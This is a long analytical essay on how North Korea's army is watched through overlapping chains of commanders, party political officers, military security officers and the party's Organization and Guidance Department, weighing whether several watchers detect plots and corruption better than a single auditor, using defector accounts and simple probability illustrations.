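# Commanders, political officers and security officers in North Korea's army: how the overlapping chains work and whether they beat a single auditor

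## The army, the party and the question of who watches whom

The Korean People's Army (KPA), North Korea's armed forces, has about 1.28 million active troops in a country of 25 million people. *Army of the Indoctrinated* (Hutchinson, 2022) ranks it as the fourth largest military in the world. It is a party army as much as a national one. The constitution as amended in 2019 gave the armed forces the mission of defending "to the death" the Central Committee of the ruling Workers' Party of Korea (WPK). The party keeps its own organisation inside every unit.

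Kim Jong Un holds all the offices that matter for the army. He is general secretary of the WPK and chairs its Central Military Commission (CMC), which decides military policy and senior military appointments. He also heads the State Affairs Commission, the top state office, and is the army's supreme commander. "The supreme leader" is shorthand for Kim in all of these posts. Oh (2026), in *Consolidating Kim's Rule*, reads the latest constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, as putting Kim's authority above both party and state.

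Below him, the General Staff commands military operations across the five branches (ground, special operations, naval, air and strategic forces). It stays out of political and security management, according to North Korea Leadership Watch, a website that tracks the country's elite, so it is not in charge of the people who watch its officers.

Byman and Lind (2010) write in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* that authoritarian rulers lose power either to a popular revolution or to a coup by soldiers and other insiders. An army protects a ruler from revolution but is also the most likely source of a coup. In North Korea, citizens have neither the arms nor the networks to rebel, while the army has plenty of weapons and a strong organisation (Washington Times, 2024). A ruler who weakened the army enough to stop fearing it would also lose its protection, so the Kims have kept it large and put it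 under watch. *Songun Politics and the Political Weakness of the Military in North Korea*, an article on the "military-first" policy that followed the founder Kim Il Sung's death, describes the army as having little political weight despite its role as the regime's protector, and attributes this weakness to the institutions built to control it.

### The commander and the channels around him

Orders run down the commanders' chain from the supreme leader through the General Staff to corps, divisions, regiments, battalions and companies, and each commander reports back up the same chain. If that were the only line of reporting, those at the top would know only what a unit's commander chose to tell them about it. From here on, "channel" means a line of reporting from a unit to the top that bypasses the unit's commander.

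The General Political Bureau (GPB) runs one such channel. It manages the party organisations inside the army and posts political officers to units down to the company, where they teach ideology, track officers' movements and watch commanders (North Korea Leadership Watch, 2018). Kim Dong Su, a former North Korean diplomat, writes in *Analysis of Organizational System of NK People's Army* (2022) that the GPB can also reprimand, punish or replace a commander it judges disloyal or incapable.

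The Military Security Command (MSC), the army's counterintelligence and investigation service, runs another. According to the South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *2020 Defence White Paper*, it handles military crime from investigation through to execution. Gause (2012), in *Coercion, Control, Surveillance, and Punishment*, calls it an additional layer of surveillance beyond the GPB and says its two main jobs are monitoring the high command's loyalty and finding coup plots.

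The Organization and Guidance Department (OGD) stands above both. It is a party department outside the army that supervises party life and senior appointments across the country. It has traditionally directed the GPB, but 38 North's *Changes in the KPA High Command* (2026), an analysis from a Washington-based website on North Korea, judges that changes in August 2026 probably weakened its control. According to Kim Dong Su, the OGD has the final say on military appointments at division level and higher.

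In an infantry regiment of about 2,500 troops, roughly 185 of them officers, the commander's order to send a battalion on an exercise takes effect only after the regiment's political commissar co-signs it. The commissar presides over the regiment's party committee and has his own political department, which answers to the GPB. The battalion has a political officer with two assistants, and each of its companies, of about 120 people, has a political officer too. A security officer from the MSC also works in the regiment and can have the commander followed and can listen in on his conversations. After the exercise, three accounts of it go to higher levels, and the commander has to make sure that his agrees with the other two. Hutchinson, borrowing a phrase from the North Korea specialist Robert Collins, calls this a "triple reporting system" and a tremendous burden on the commander.

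The watching in that regiment is lopsided. Security officers may tail and eavesdrop on military and administrative officials, but Kim Dong Su says they may not do the same to political officers. If he is right, the commissar answers to his own bureau and to the OGD, and no colleague in the regiment is assigned to spy on him. Kim was a diplomat, not a soldier, so his account needs checking against those of people who served in units. It is therefore partly an open question how closely the KPA fits the ideal of several watchers who also watch each other.

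### What a channel is meant to find

People who praise or mock this system often have different offences in mind. A channel may be meant to detect at least three kinds, and they behave very differently.

Plots against the leader are rare and involve few people, who hide them as well as they can. A leader who misses one may be overthrown or killed. A watcher has to notice something small, like a unit moving without permission or a meeting between officers who have no reason to meet.

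Disloyal opinion is far more common and much easier to find, because people voice their complaints to others. The party routinely collects it at weekly and monthly meetings, where members confess their own faults and criticise one another's. Political officers are close enough to hear complaints made elsewhere.

Theft and the sale of posts involve more people than a plot does, and they leave traces, such as missing fuel or an unqualified man in a good job. A watcher ought to find them easily, but he can also take a share. Joining a plot would mean risking execution for an uncertain reward, while he profits at once from keeping quiet about stolen rice and can probably go on profiting.

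A system can do well against coups and badly against corruption. The Washington Times reports that the Kims have crushed every military challenge so far. Yet in 2026 the regime announced that a senior GPB official had been running a trade in army posts, which 38 North does not regard as a direct challenge to Kim's power. The security services also tend to blur the line between careless talk and plotting. Yang Uk, a security specialist at the Asan Institute in Seoul, told The Washington Times that voicing a stray thought is "as good as a coup for the security services". An agency that treats the two alike can look vigilant by recording careless remarks, even if it is bad at catching plotters or thieves.

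### The comparison

With a fixed amount of money and people for watching a regiment, is the ruler better served by several overlapping watchers, who report separately and watch each other, or by a single auditor, meaning one body with sole responsibility for inspecting and reporting on the unit?

Whether overlapping chains work better than a single auditor depends on four criteria. Detection is the chance that a real offence gets reported to the top. False alarms are reports against people who did nothing. Resistance to collusion is how hard it is for the guilty to bribe or frighten the watchers into silence. The fourth is disruption to the unit's work, which includes hours spent on reports, orders that wait for a second signature, and officers who avoid any decision that might look odd. Kim Dong Su writes that KPA commanders cannot settle important operations, training or administration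 without consulting the political side. This disrupts every unit's work every day, whether or not anyone in it is guilty.

The case for several watchers starts from redundancy. If several bodies do the same job, one may catch an offence that another misses. Suppose, for illustration, that each watcher independently catches 60% of real offences. Two watchers would then miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), and three would miss about 6%. A single auditor who catches 90% would do better than two such watchers but worse than three.

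That multiplication is valid only if the channels are independent, meaning that one channel's failure or corruption leaves the others' chance of success unchanged. If one of the traveller's clocks runs on a battery and the other on mains power, a power cut stops only one. If both are plugged into the same socket, a power cut stops both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several channels fail together. In an army, the common cause might be a patron who protects the commander, the commissar and the security officer alike, or a blind spot that all three picked up in the same training. If the three watchers always fail together, they catch 60% between them, the same as one would alone.

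38 North notes that senior officers rotate between the GPB and the MSC, so the two bodies may be less independent than an organisation chart suggests. An officer who has worked in both knows where each one fails to look, and he has friends in both. He may also know where his old colleagues hide things, which could make him better at catching them. Even so, the rotation makes it hard to trust an estimate that simply multiplies the two bodies' chances of missing something.

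Collusion is an agreement between watcher and watched, or among watchers, to hide something from the person they report to. A cashier who steals from the till and splits the money with the supervisor who counts the till is colluding. Unlike a common-cause failure, collusion requires somebody to agree to it. A thief facing three watchers has to bribe all three, and any of them might betray him. But watchers who meet every day in the same regiment can strike bargains with each other, while an auditor who comes from outside and leaves again has less time to make friends. We need evidence to tell which of these effects is larger.

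If the ruler acts on any single accusation, adding watchers produces more false alarms. Suppose each of the three watchers wrongly accuses 5% of innocent units in a year, independently of the others. About 14% of innocent units would then face at least one accusation. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut false alarms to under 1%, but detection would fall to about 65%, not much better than one watcher alone and well below the good auditor. The effect of adding watchers therefore depends largely on how the ruler uses their reports.

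Rivalry probably makes this worse. According to Gause, the security agencies have often fought over jurisdiction while trying to prove their loyalty to the leader. That gives each agency a reason to report a weak suspicion before a competitor does. In 1996 and 1997 the security services hunted officers who had studied at Moscow's Frunze Military Academy. Kim Kwang-jin, a defector who was in Pyongyang at the time, told The Washington Times that the services also rounded up exchange students.

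A ruler may also want several watchers so that none becomes too powerful. Gause counts the fragmentation of the security apparatus as a weakness because it hampers coordination, but he adds that it stops any one security force from growing into a threat to the regime. A single auditor with sole knowledge of every regiment would be such a threat. The Kims might therefore keep the overlapping system even if it detected less than an auditor would, so its survival is poor evidence that it detects more.

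### Why the evidence is thin

Nobody outside North Korea can count how often the channels succeed, and it isn't clear that anybody inside can either. The state is closed and releases what suits it. *'Intensify' education, control to prevent corruption in army, North Korean leader says* (Gökce, 2026), a report on the 2026 corruption case for Turkey's Anadolu Agency, relies on North Korea's own news agency for its account of the crime, the court's penalties and the lesson Kim drew. 38 North warns that state media reports on the case are too sparse to show the full extent of it.

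The other sources have interests too. South Korea's defence ministry is describing an enemy's army. Hutchinson's book draws on sixteen interviews with escapees, some arranged through an association of North Korean political victims, and its publisher is a human rights group that campaigns against the regime. The interviewees may well be telling the truth, but they differ from people who stayed and did well out of the system, such as corrupt commissars in comfortable postings, who seldom give interviews.

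Selection is a bigger problem than bias, I would guess most historians of secret police would say, because failures become known only on exposure.

A channel leaves no visible evidence when it deters a plot or when it is currently failing. Even the exposed cases can be hard to classify. In the mid-1990s loyalist troops stormed the headquarters of the Sixth Corps, near the Chinese border, and the regime executed an unknown number of its officers. The Washington Times says it is still unclear whether they had plotted a coup or quarrelled over the spoils of trade with China, so the case may not be an example of the watchers catching a plot.

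The regime has outlasted many predictions of its collapse, including a 1997 forecast by a team of US government and outside experts that it would fall within five years. Overlapping watchers may have contributed much or little to that survival, so it does not settle whether they work better than a single auditor. Byman and Lind list six tools that keep the Kims in power, and measures against coups are only one of them. The others include force, control of information and buying elite support.

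No single good source exists, so the answer has to come from several imperfect kinds of evidence. Official documents and organisation charts show who is supposed to report to whom. Defectors and former officials describe what happens inside units, and the known cases since 1995 include some that the watchers caught and some that they missed. Comparisons across countries cover the coups and lost battles of many armies, a larger sample than one closed state can provide. Formal models show when adding a watcher helps and when it hinders, and experiments with inspectors and auditors measure detection directly, though under much milder conditions than those in a North Korean regiment. The newest evidence comes from tests of AI monitors, where designers of automated forces face the same choice between one checker and several.

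## What official documents and organisation charts say

North Korea publishes very little about how it runs its army, so the documents on the overlapping chains are a mix of party rules, charts from South Korea's defence ministry, and studies by outside analysts who piece the structure together from these and from defectors. The party rules come closest to a legal basis. The Eighth Party Congress approved a new text in January 2021, but it did not appear in open media, and outsiders know it because NK News obtained a copy. *The Revision of the Rules of the Workersʼ Party of Korea* (Kim, Lee and Yang, 2022) reports that it contains critical changes. Some of the wording in an older charter, whose articles on the army North Korea Leadership Watch reproduces, may therefore no longer be in force, but the charter still shows what the party wanted from its organisation inside the army.

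### The commander's line

The CMC appoints corps commanders, subject to the OGD's approval, and both bodies are outside the commanders' own chain. At a meeting on 28 May 2025 the CMC replaced six corps commanders, the head of the Artillery Bureau and the director of the MSC, according to 38 North's *North Korea Reiterates Party’s Precedence Over the Military* (2025). The supreme leader himself grants ranks. Gause (2006), in *North Korean Civil-Military Trends*, counts about 1,200 promotions of generals by Kim Jong Il, the present leader's father, on 15 occasions up to April 2006. He granted 664 of them in April 1992, a few months after he became supreme commander.

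Orders run from the KPA's Supreme Command through the General Staff's Operations Bureau to about 17 corps-level units, and then down to the company. North Korea Leadership Watch's *KPA General Staff* adds that the GPB and the MSC must obey the General Staff's military plans and guidance, and that some of its vice chiefs inspect units. But none of these sources describes a commander as having any power to inspect or discipline the political officer or the security officer who serves alongside him.

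Senior commanders can report on political officers. According to North Korea Leadership Watch, corps commanders spend about twelve weeks between postings at the Kim Il Sung University of Politics in Pyongyang, where they must give information about their subordinates, their colleagues and the KPA's commissars. But the university belongs to the GPB, so a commander who complains about a commissar is complaining to the commissar's own bureau while waiting to learn his next posting.

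### The party committee and the political officers

Article 47 of the older charter puts a party organisation in every unit and places all of them under one party committee for the whole army, which works under the party's Central Committee and reports to it regularly. Under article 48, each committee teaches ideology, manages party discipline, strengthens party leadership in military work and keeps the unit on full alert, so its remit covers almost everything the unit does. Under article 51, the GPB and its branches act as the political arm of the committee at their level.

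Kim Dong Su calls the party committee the collective leading body of its unit, and the political department a working-level office that carries out the committee's decisions. The commander sits on the committee and can, at least in principle, argue his case there, but the commissar both chairs the committee and runs the political department. Likewise, as of 2018, the GPB's director also chaired the army-wide committee.

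According to Kim Dong Su, a company's party cell meets monthly, party organisations in battalions and regiments hold general meetings at least every three months, and those in divisions and corps hold a delegates' conference every three years to elect their committees. An inspection from above brings an extra session, called a meeting of ideological struggle. A commander who belongs to the party therefore faces regular criticism, even if nobody suspects him of anything.

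Political officers come to a unit from outside. In a report on the May 2025 meeting quoted by The Korea Times (2025), North Korea's state news agency said the CMC "newly appointed" commanders but "newly dispatched some political commissars". The wording follows a doctrine that Kim Dong Su traces to January 1969, when Kim Jong Il called the commissar the representative the party sends to an army unit.

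The GPB's Organization Bureau directs these officers and holds much of the GPB's power over careers and money. It plans the party life of every unit, and North Korea Leadership Watch reports that an officer's score for party life is the main criterion for his promotion. Its accounting section audits about three dozen trading companies and production units that belong to the General Staff and the defence ministry. The bureau also has eight regional offices close to the corps headquarters. According to 38 North, the bureau's head from 2022 to 2026 was in charge of personnel affairs in both the GPB and the defence ministry. The bureau thus assessed officers, audited their businesses and handled appointments, which put its staff in a good position to sell posts. It is at the centre of the 2026 corruption case.

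The table shows how far down each chain reaches. It uses Kim Dong Su's account for the party side and takes unit strengths from Hutchinson and North Korea Leadership Watch. For the security service, it relies on Gause, who states that the service has its own agencies down to battalion level.

| Unit | Typical strength | Party body | Political side | Security officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corps | 40,000–70,000 | Party committee | Political department under a commissar | Yes |
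| Division | about 12,800 | Party committee | Political department under a commissar | Yes |
| Regiment | about 2,500 | Party committee | Political department under a commissar | Yes |
| Battalion | about 555 | Party committee | Political officer and two assistants | Yes |
| Company | about 120 | Party cell | Political officer | Disputed |

The sources disagree about how far down the political and security chains reach. Hutchinson places political officers down to the platoon, while Kim Dong Su and North Korea Leadership Watch place them only down to the company. Hutchinson also puts the MSC at "each level of command", which may or may not include companies. If Gause is right that the MSC stops at the battalion, the political officer is the only watcher stationed within a company of 120 soldiers, and the two chains first overlap at the battalion.

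### Orders and the political officer's consent

Sources differ on whether a commander's order needs the political officer's consent. Hutchinson, citing South Korea's Unification Ministry, says the political officer must co-sign it. Kim Dong Su describes a looser arrangement in which the GPB cannot issue operational or administrative orders itself, but commanders must consult it and the commissar may block an order that goes against the party's line. In their passages on command, the South Korean white papers give the General Staff authority over operations and the GPB responsibility for party organs and ideology, but mention neither a signature nor a veto.

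If a battalion commander needs the political officer's signature to move his men and the political officer is away, the battalion has to wait until somebody finds him, whereas it could move without him if he only had a veto. Requiring a signature therefore slows the unit down more on ordinary days, but it is also the better defence against a coup, because the political officer can stop a suspicious order by doing nothing.

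Requiring an officer to sign orders can also make failures harder to detect. If an order he signed turns out badly, he shares the blame and has a reason to help the commander hide the result. He would probably be freer to report it if he had merely failed to object. How often this happens in the KPA is unknown, but the same problem would arise with anyone who both approves decisions and reports on them.

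The two accounts may be compatible. Kim Dong Su limits the duty to consult to "important" operations, training and administration, and perhaps only those orders need the second signature. Without the text of a regulation, outsiders can't tell which matters count as important. A cautious commander would presumably ask for the signature whenever he was in doubt.

### The security officers

The CMC also appoints the director of the MSC. Jo Kyong Chol held that post from 2009 to 2025, and 38 North judges that he built up the service's organisation and jurisdiction. Among KPA officials, only O Jin U, defence minister for 19 years, stayed longer in one job. A security service led by one man for 16 years is likely to reflect his friendships and blind spots, regardless of its formal position.

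Security officers in a unit look for spies and dissidents and track troop movements. In these accounts, they do not sign orders and cannot veto them. They are dangerous to a commander because their service controls criminal cases.

Sources disagree on whether security officers may watch political officers. Kim Dong Su says they may not. Gause describes the security service as a counterweight to the GPB and writes that even the GPB's political officers are "not immune from its close scrutiny". Sixteen years separate the two accounts, so the rule may have changed. Both could also be right about different levels. A regimental security officer might need permission to open a file on a commissar, while his headquarters could do so on the leader's order, but this is a guess. The disagreement matters because if no colleague in the regiment may watch the commissar, he is the easiest person there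 to corrupt safely.

### The Organization and Guidance Department

The OGD works from Pyongyang, and none of these sources describes OGD officers resident in regiments. Kim Dong Su names the two sections that deal with the army. Section 4 exercises the department's final say on senior appointments, so it vets both commanders and the commissars who watch them. Section 13 supervises party life. It receives frequent reports on operations, administration, security work, officers' abilities and their ideological leanings, and works out countermeasures.

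Those reports reach Section 13 through the organisation division of the GPB, so the OGD's day-to-day knowledge of the army depends largely on that division's honesty. If the division is corrupt, the OGD has to find out some other way, most obviously by sending its own inspectors. Kim Dong Su ranks an OGD inspection as the highest that the army can undergo. North Korea Leadership Watch counts two large-scale OGD inspections of the GPB in the 25 years before 2018. That is not many for a supervisor that depends on the GPB for its routine information, although smaller checks may have left no public trace.

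The OGD blocks officers' careers, though not their orders, and consolidates assessments of their loyalty and effectiveness into reports for the supreme leader, according to Hutchinson. Other party departments are also involved in the army. Kim Dong Su describes a Military Department that checks operations and administration in corps and divisions and sends representatives to them in wartime. 38 North mentions a Department of Political Leadership of the Military, which Pak Jong Chon headed in 2025. When he appeared at military colleges that February, he upstaged the head of the GPB, so the GPB may have had a rival supervisor by then.

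### How the layers built up

The arrangement of commander, political officer and secret policeman is Soviet in origin, though Gause says only that the KPA's structure combines Soviet and Chinese elements. The Bolsheviks attached commissars to Red Army commanders in 1918, and the secret police soon set up "special departments" inside the army. Soviet leaders reversed themselves several times on whether commissars should share command, and in October 1942 settled on a single commander with a political deputy. North Korea instead gave its commissars more authority over time.

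The GPB dates from October 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and has existed in roughly its present form since the 1960s. The party set up its military committee, now the CMC, in 1962. At the end of that decade Kim Il Sung purged a group of senior generals, including his defence minister, Kim Chang Bong. The purge peaked in January 1969. Kim Dong Su dates the statement about commissars as the party's representatives to the same month. The timing suggests that Kim Il Sung thought some generals had become too independent and responded by strengthening the party's representative in each headquarters.

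Kim Jong Il used the GPB as his route into the army, beginning in 1975 with a campaign to spread his father's doctrine among the troops. Since the 1970s, the GPB has ranked above both the General Staff and the defence ministry. North Korea Leadership Watch adds that the GPB's part in the succession exposed it to bureaucratic infighting.

By the early 1990s Kim Jong Il was receiving daily reports from the General Staff, the General Political Bureau (GPB) and the Political Security Department. Gause calls this a "three-channel system". The GPB's reports covered the activities of every general in the army. The Organisation and Guidance Department, which Kim also controlled, kept the GPB itself under surveillance.

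The security service grew next. Gause writes that it rose from a bureau to a command in the mid-1990s, allegedly because it had helped to uncover corruption in the Sixth Corps in 1995. The people assigned to watch the corps from inside had not reported that corruption. In 1998 the service, whose job had been to watch soldiers, also took over important policing work from civilian authorities, and its commander led investigations of party officials who had dealt with foreigners over investment.

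The GPB has since lost some of its standing. In 2016 the Seventh Party Congress deleted a provision that had given it the same authority as the CMC in military affairs, according to *The Revisions to the Rules of the WPK*, from the Korea Economic Institute of America. Article 30 of the 2021 rules made the CMC the party's highest military body. In May 2025 the CMC demoted the GPB's director, Jong Kyong Thaek, from four stars to three, which 38 North calls the lowest rank for a serving director since the 1970s.

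Most of the additions followed a scare or a change of leader, and the older bodies usually stayed. Each leader seems to have wanted one more channel that he could trust. Nothing in this history suggests that anyone designed the channels to be independent of each other.

### Parallel lines or one hub

South Korean charts place the army's monitoring bodies side by side. The *2018 Defense White Paper*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, shows the supreme commander at the top and the GPB, the General Staff and North Korea's defence ministry in a row below him. Smaller boxes for the MSC and the Guard Command sit just above the row. The Guard Command protects the leader's family and can put down a coup, and according to Gause it also keeps senior political and military officials under surveillance. The text beside the chart lists only the three bodies in the row as under the supreme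 commander. Two years later, the South Korean ministry listed all five. The OGD appears in neither account of the command structure.

The charts show the General Political Bureau (GPB) and the Military Security Command (MSC) as parallel channels that meet only at the leader. They omit the party's Organisation and Guidance Department (OGD), but that is weak evidence that the OGD doesn't link the two. A defence ministry charting who would command an invasion has little reason to include a party department that issues no military orders.

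In Hutchinson's account, the lines converge one step earlier. Following Collins, he writes that the commander, the political officer and the security officer report separately up to the OGD, which controls the GPB and, through it, the MSC. He adds, as an exception, that Kim Jong Un also gives the MSC direct orders as supreme commander. On this account, the channels are separate inside the regiment and meet at the OGD in Pyongyang.

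The claim that the OGD directs the GPB has good support. Kim Dong Su describes the OGD sections that do this, and 38 North agrees, at least for the years before August 2026. North Korea Leadership Watch reconciles this with the charts by explaining that the GPB is technically under the State Affairs Commission and the CMC but reports to the OGD and takes direction from it. That website is an affiliate of 38 North, so the two shouldn't count as separate sources, but Collins, Kim Dong Su and the 38 North analysts are three fairly distinct ones.

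The claim that the OGD controls the MSC through the GPB has much weaker support. Gause wrote in 2006 that the security service belonged to the defence ministry on paper but worked under the direct control of the State Security Agency, the civilian secret police. The white papers put it directly under the supreme commander. These three accounts can't all be true of the same period, though the arrangement may have changed between them. Gause also saw the service as a counterweight to the GPB, which fits badly with Hutchinson's account because a service that reported through the GPB could do little to check it.

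The three accounts differ on who handles a regimental security officer's report that the commissar is selling posts. On the white-paper chart, the report goes up the MSC to its director and then to Kim. On Gause's account, it may pass through the State Security Agency, which has no obvious stake in protecting a commissar. On Hutchinson's, it passes through the GPB, where the commissar's superiors may be taking a share of the money. Kim has the right to give the MSC direct orders, but that helps only if he already suspects something and asks.

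Sending reports through a shared office can reduce detection. In the earlier illustration, each watcher independently catches 60% of offences, so the GPB and the MSC together catch 84%. If both reports on a case pass through one office that forwards 80% of cases and suppresses the rest, detection falls to 67%. A third watcher under the same office would raise it only to 75%, and no number of further watchers could raise it above 80%. Past a certain point, the ruler gains more from an honest office, or from a reporting line that bypasses the shared one, than from another officer in the regiment.

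On the whole, the documents favour a mixture of the two readings. The GPB and the OGD are best counted as one channel, because the OGD gets its routine information from the GPB, which it supervises. The MSC is the only plausible second channel, and whether it has its own line to the leader is the biggest open question about the structure. Collins's phrase "triple reporting system" is accurate in that there are three reports, but one of them comes from the commander, who is the person under suspicion.

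### One man at the top

Every version puts Kim Jong Un at the top. He chairs the State Affairs Commission, and Article 89 of the amended constitution, reproduced in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*, makes its chairman supreme commander of all the armed forces and gives him command of the nuclear weapons. If the channels really are parallel, only he has a formal right to compare their reports. But an army of well over a million produces far more reports than one man can read, so somebody has to choose which ones he sees.

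Gause describes Kim Jong Il's way of ruling as "hub-and-spoke", with many separate chains of command that ran to him personally rather than to the OGD. After 1998, information from the army and the security forces reached his office through his personal secretariat. Lines that look separate on a white-paper chart may therefore have merged before they reached him, and a chief secretary who wanted to protect a general could in theory have delayed every report about that general. Gause doesn't say that this happened, but he does say that officials gained power from their closeness to the leader and their control over the flow of information.

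*Songun Politics and the Political Weakness of the Military in North Korea* attributes the army's political weakness to the design of three institutions: the GPB, the CMC and the National Defence Commission, which was the top state body under Kim Jong Il. It argues that all three let the leader keep firm control of the army while he praised it in public.

Gause's account of the high command partly challenges this. He judged in 2006 that the army had become as influential as the party, or even more so. Officers had become the largest group in Kim Jong Il's entourage by 2003, and more than half of his public activities in 2004 and 2005 concerned the military. Gause thought the generals had something close to a veto on many issues.

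The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Gause also concluded that the generals gave counsel and did not lead on policy, and noted that the Foreign Ministry, not the National Defence Commission, announced in February 2005 that the country had nuclear weapons. An interest group can win arguments about its budget and still have no say over who watches it or who gets promoted. The army's weakness also does not prove that the channels work well. Gause lists surveillance and overlapping command structures among the tools that kept it loyal, but also bigger defence budgets, promotions and privileges for the high command. Such rewards may keep a general out of politics without anyone having to watch him.

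### What a chart leaves out

Organisation charts are least reliable at showing whether people use the reporting lines as drawn. Gause writes that in North Korea secret circulars, decrees and orders override the published rules, and that the actual process differs from the formal one. Several of the lines he describes appear on no white-paper chart. Pak Chae Kyong, a deputy director of the GPB, apparently had permission to bypass his own chain and report directly to Kim Jong Il. Defectors said that Kim Myong Kuk, a corps commander, had unofficial channels through mid-level commanders, which Kim Jong Il used to learn what younger officers thought. A third general, Kim Tu Nam, ran an office of 21 men assigned to watch the army's officers.

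Private lines like these could make the system better at detection than it looks, because a corrupt commissar can't bribe an informant he doesn't know about. They could equally mean that the leader no longer believed reports from the official channels, and an organisation chart would look the same in either case.

The chart would also look the same if a post were empty. After O Jin U died in 1995, Kim Jong Il left the defence ministry without a minister for more than seven months, and when the next minister died in February 1997, Kim did not appoint a successor until September 1998. Since August 2026 one man has apparently held both the GPB and the defence ministry, so he fills two of the three boxes in the white paper's main row. The CMC all but vanished from the North Korean press after 1998. Gause reported that some analysts thought it no longer played a vigorous part in military policy,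 but fifteen years after that report the party rules made it the highest military body.

Even basic facts about officers' ranks become public by accident. State media reported the Central Military Commission meeting of May 2025 without naming the new corps commanders or the new head of the Military Security Command, and did not mention that the director of the General Political Bureau had lost a star. 38 North confirmed the demotion from photographs of his uniform the following day.

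## What defectors and former officials report from inside units

Most of what outsiders know about the channels in an ordinary company comes from people who served in one and later escaped. Hutchinson's interviews with sixteen former soldiers give the most detail. He and a colleague held them by video over six days in December 2020, for about 50 minutes each. The soldiers' service spanned 1979 to 2019, and their final ranks ranged from lance corporal to first lieutenant. People at that level saw a lot of informants, evening meetings and small bribes, but rarely what happened to a report after it left the battalion.

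### Informants and the security officer

A witness from a border guard unit, who had close knowledge of army security, described a company of 100 to 120 soldiers with two security officers. One handled the first and third platoons and the other the second. Each squad had an informant, who told the officer about the soldiers' political attitudes, the unit's internal affairs and news from abroad. The officers used these reports to work out who might try to escape. Another witness, posted to the front line with South Korea in the 2010s, served in a platoon with three informants. Ordinary soldiers knew who one of them was, but only men with at least ten years' service could identify the other two.

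Three informers per platoon makes about nine in a company of three platoons. Gause, relying on the defector Yun Tae-il, gives six or seven per company. Those figures imply that between one soldier in 13 and one in 20 was informing. Gause also says each battalion has one security officer and its companies have none, which doesn't fit the border witness's account. Border units may get more security officers because soldiers there have the best chance of crossing into China.

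On either account, the reports of many informants end up with one officer. The two officers in the border company divided the platoons between them, so the second officer added coverage, but no soldier was watched by both. Each platoon's officer was the same kind of bottleneck as a shared office in Pyongyang would be.

None of these witnesses explains how the army's security officers recruit informants. The closest account concerns the civilian secret police. A former agent, whose testimony Gause reproduces, said that an officer picks someone with a bad family background or another flaw, beats him, makes him write down his misdeeds and threatens him with three or four years in prison. The officer then offers to forgive him in return for a favour. Defectors told Gause that most informants informed for protection in case they got into trouble, and only some for pay.

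We can only infer whether army security officers recruit in this way, but they would have the means. According to a witness who joined in 2012, recruits at boot camp had to list every foreign film they had seen. Their instructors promised to forgive whatever was on the list and to punish anything left off it. Two friends who had watched a film together went to different units, where one listed it and the other did not. Somebody compared the lists, and the second man was punished. A security officer with access to such lists would know what to threaten each soldier with. The case is also a small example of how separate reports can expose an omission when neither person can be sure what the other has written.

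According to Gause, army informants report on spies in the unit, rumours about the Kim family and the behaviour of individual soldiers. Theft is not on Gause's list, though "behaviour" could cover it. The MSC reports on generals' ideological leanings, friendships and daily activities, and one of Gause's sources adds that for officers above the rank of major general, either the driver or the senior deputy is an informant. The defence minister collects these reports and similar ones from the GPB, then forwards both sets to the leader's secretariat. If that is right, both channels pass through the minister just before they reach the top.

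Careless talk is reported quickly through this network. In 2018 a drunken private at an underground rocket store complained about party policy, somebody reported him to the civilian secret police, and he got a year in a labour camp. Soldiers with complaints found the channels much less useful. According to a 2019 news account cited by Hutchinson, three women in the Third Corps deserted and wandered for three months after their superiors sexually abused them and they felt unable to report it. On paper, they could have gone to a political officer or a security officer, either of whom could have bypassed the commander.

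### Self-criticism and the personnel file

Self-criticism sessions (*saenghwal chonghwa*) are compulsory for every citizen, not only party members. Gause says the population as a whole averages one session a week, but the front-line witness described one every evening. People watch each other partly to have something to say. The same witness recalled that the warning the squad leader stressed most at these meetings was "your short [careless] tongue could strangle your long neck". Soldiers who hear that warning probably confess mostly to minor faults, such as a dirty rifle.

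The political officer doesn't run most of these meetings himself. One witness estimated that only 10 to 15 soldiers in a company belonged to the party, and the other 130 or so to its Youth League. The league's secretary in the company was the chief master sergeant, who also carried out the daily schedule and oversaw routine administration. Much of what the political officer heard about ordinary soldiers must therefore have come through a man who worked with the commander all day, though this is an inference and no witness complained of it.

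How a session gets recorded in the file is the least documented part of the process. None of the witnesses Hutchinson quotes saw a political officer write up a meeting. Soldiers attended the sessions, and North Korea Leadership Watch reports that an officer's score for party life weighs heavily in his promotion. Somebody has to turn what happens in the sessions into a score, presumably the political officer.

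Further up, the OGD uses self-criticism sessions as its main tool of control, and the party committees it controls inside units compile situation reports for the supreme leader, according to Hutchinson's account of Robert Collins's study of the department. Collins is a well-informed analyst but never worked inside the system. He spent 31 years with the US military in Korea, finishing as a political adviser to the commander of the combined American and South Korean forces. The Committee for Human Rights in North Korea, which published both his study and Hutchinson's book, announced the study as an account of a "citadel of totalitarian control and political terror" (HRNK 2019). An advocacy group would be more inclined to overstate the department's reach than to understate it. Gause, writing in 2012, knew of only three investigations that the OGD had led itself, none of them of the army.

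These files matter because soldiers' careers depend on them. An enlisted man can become a non-commissioned officer after three to five years of exemplary service if he has acceptable *songbun*, the class label each family carries from its conduct before and during the Korean War. A lieutenant can rise to company commander after another four to six years. Party membership is scarce, and a successful applicant first spends about a year as a candidate. Whoever writes the assessments can therefore sell favorable ones. Hutchinson cites reports that soldiers from rich families pay their superiors for promotions and easy duty, and that some pay over $500 for a good first posting.

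An officer with a good record may still be punished for what his relatives do. An anonymous contact in North Hamgyong Province told Daily NK, a Seoul news outlet that relies on such contacts in the North, about a Ninth Corps officer whose relative had defected. The authorities sent him home from Pyongyang, imprisoned him on arrival and took away his party membership. Nothing in the account suggests that he had done anything wrong himself. If he hadn't, the case counts as a false alarm, although the regime would probably consider it a precaution.

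### Officers who protect each other

At headquarters level, the political and security chains watch each other. The MSC keeps agents inside the GPB, according to Gause, and has its own political department to keep its staff loyal. Inside companies, however, none of Hutchinson's witnesses describes a political officer reporting a security officer, or the reverse.

According to these accounts, the company security officer in the border witness's unit was himself smuggling fuel, cigarettes and alcohol in from China. One shipment contained a USB drive with Chinese films and information about South Korea's economy. His wife reported him, but he paid a bribe in Chinese currency and escaped punishment.

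In an example from the political side, a fire in a Pyongyang barracks destroyed the portraits of Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il on the day of Kim Jong Il's funeral procession. Somebody would normally have been severely punished, but the unit's party secretary decided not to report the fire. The unit answered directly to its branch command, so fewer people were in a position to ask questions, and nobody was punished.

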